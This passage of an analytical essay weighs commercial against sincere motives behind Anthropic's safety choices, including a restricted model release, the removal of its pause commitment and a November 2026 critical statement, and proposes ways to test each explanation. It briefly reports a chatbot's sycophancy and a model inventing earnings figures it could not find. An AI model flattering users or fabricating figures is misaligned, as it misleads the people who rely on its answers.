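Researchers could test the advertising explanation by checking whether companies readily publish dangers that imply great skill and keep quiet about those that make the product look bad. For example, a warning that a model can break into a bank's computers implies that it is very good at programming, while a warning that a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier implies nothing attractive.

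The evidence is mixed. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy until the fault became a public embarrassment, which fits the commercial explanation. But the company later volunteered that a model had invented earnings figures it could not find, which was poor publicity. The delay of Mythos is a poor test by itself, because a company that wanted time to fix software and a company that wanted publicity could both have released the model after nine weeks. Anthropic's internal records might separate these motives by showing whether the release date depended on progress with patches and safeguards, or on a rival's launch or a need for revenue.

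### The withdrawal of the pause commitment

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this unilateral commitment, which could have cost Anthropic far more than its restriction of Mythos six weeks later.

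Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, and the science of evaluation could not show definitively whether a model had crossed them.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that considers the strongest level of security against theft of model weights "currently not possible".

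The first two reasons correspond to the rival explanations of ease of measurement and government priorities. Competition also mattered. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. The public may therefore learn more about the risks, while Anthropic has more freedom to continue despite them.

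The timing is consistent with prediction 5. A promise to pause does not restrict a company while the threshold is distant, and Anthropic changed the policy as higher levels came closer. The company says it could have kept the old structure and defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. If so, Anthropic deserves credit for choosing the more open way to change the policy, but the change still weakened its commitment.

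A company whose leaders sincerely feared AI might have made the same change if they thought a pause would only let a less careful rival overtake them. One way to tell this motive from a purely commercial one is to check whether the company supports strict rules for every developer, itself included. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. But it also shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that draft stronger than a rival federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

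### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that can improve itself. It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes the statement as challenging the gap between the company's branding and its conduct.

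Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the statement's signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the AI safety researcher Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart also signed. This range of views makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's complaint. But most signatories have no inside knowledge of Anthropic's decisions, and a few run their own AI companies.

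The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate, but "quietly" is a poor description of the February change, which the company explained at length on the day it took effect. The charge about motives is harder to judge, because every company tries to attract investors and a safe company would also advertise its safety.

Amodei had answered similar criticisms in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin's examples included the end of the pause commitment, deals for $500 billion of computing power and the draft bill. Amodei agreed that Anthropic had made some mistakes but defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's examples. Mowshowitz accepted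 that they had been costly but thought other considerations had compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

Amodei also called the strategy behind these choices a "race to the top". Under this strategy, commercial success is part of the safety plan, because a company that shows how to build AI responsibly can raise standards across the industry, and it has much more influence if its own models are among the best.

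Some people who share Amodei's fears don't think Anthropic acts on them. In the post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a company building a technology it considers so dangerous has a duty to do everything in its power to change the circumstances that make it race. He doesn't think Anthropic is doing so. Soares may be right about that duty, but people can fail to live up to sincere beliefs, especially when living up to them would cost billions of dollars.

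### When an explanation fits every outcome

If the commercial explanation counts every possible decision as commercially useful, it cannot predict which one a company will make. A determined defender could use it to account for all of these events, describing Anthropic's restriction of Mythos as advertising and its release of Fable 5 as collecting the revenue. The defender could also say that a test that finds a danger proves the company's candour to customers, and that one that finds nothing reassures them.

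Suppose a reader considers a commercial motive and a sincere fear of catastrophe equally likely before April 2026. The reader expects a purely commercial company to restrict a model like Mythos 10% of the time, and a fearful one to do so 30% of the time. The restriction then shifts the odds to three to one in favour of fear. If a defender of the commercial explanation later decides that the publicity made restriction just as likely under a commercial motive, the odds stay even and the restriction is not evidence for either motive.

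But if that 10% is raised to 30%, other companies should also hold back dangerous models fairly often, since they want publicity too. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly despite rating it "Critical" for cybersecurity. Perhaps its safeguards were good enough, or a second restriction would have attracted less publicity. Either explanation is reasonable, but each adds an assumption to the original theory.

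Amodei's "race to the top" can become as flexible as the commercial explanation. Anthropic can justify a costly safeguard as showing the industry what is possible, and a faster launch as keeping the company at the frontier, where it has influence. If safety justifies both, the company's stated beliefs also predict very little. Supporters of either explanation would have to say beforehand which decision would change their minds.

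### Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers could compare Anthropic's testing before and after its stock market listing. The company's leaders and most of its staff will probably stay the same, but it will face quarterly pressure from shareholders. Researchers could record how it divides its testing now and check again in two years. If tests that could delay a product became rarer while the models remained as dangerous, commercial pressure would be a better explanation than the founders' beliefs. Changes in law or government testing could also affect the mix of tests, so researchers would need to follow developers whose ownership had not changed as well.

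Job moves could provide evidence about whether researchers' own beliefs influence which topics companies study. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI under human control, and the team's co-leader Jan Leike moved to Anthropic. If work on a topic regularly grows at the new employer and shrinks at the old one after such moves, individual researchers' beliefs probably matter a good deal. It would be necessary to check the order of events, because a company may stop supporting a topic first and lose its staff as a result.

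A court or regulator could test whether fear of liability discourages safety research by comparing similar companies before and after a law protected good-faith research from use as evidence of negligence. If companies then began to study faults they had avoided, fear of creating evidence had probably held them back. A change in which tests they published would be less informative, since they might already have been running those tests in private.

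Outside researchers could test, without a new law, whether developers choose safety evaluations for commercial reasons or because some problems are easier to measure. They could give every major developer two free, well-validated tests that take the same time to run, one for a fault that costs little to fix and one for harm caused by a popular feature, such as a chatbot's long-term memory. If difficulty had been the obstacle, developers should adopt both. If most adopted only the first, a commercial motive would be much more likely.
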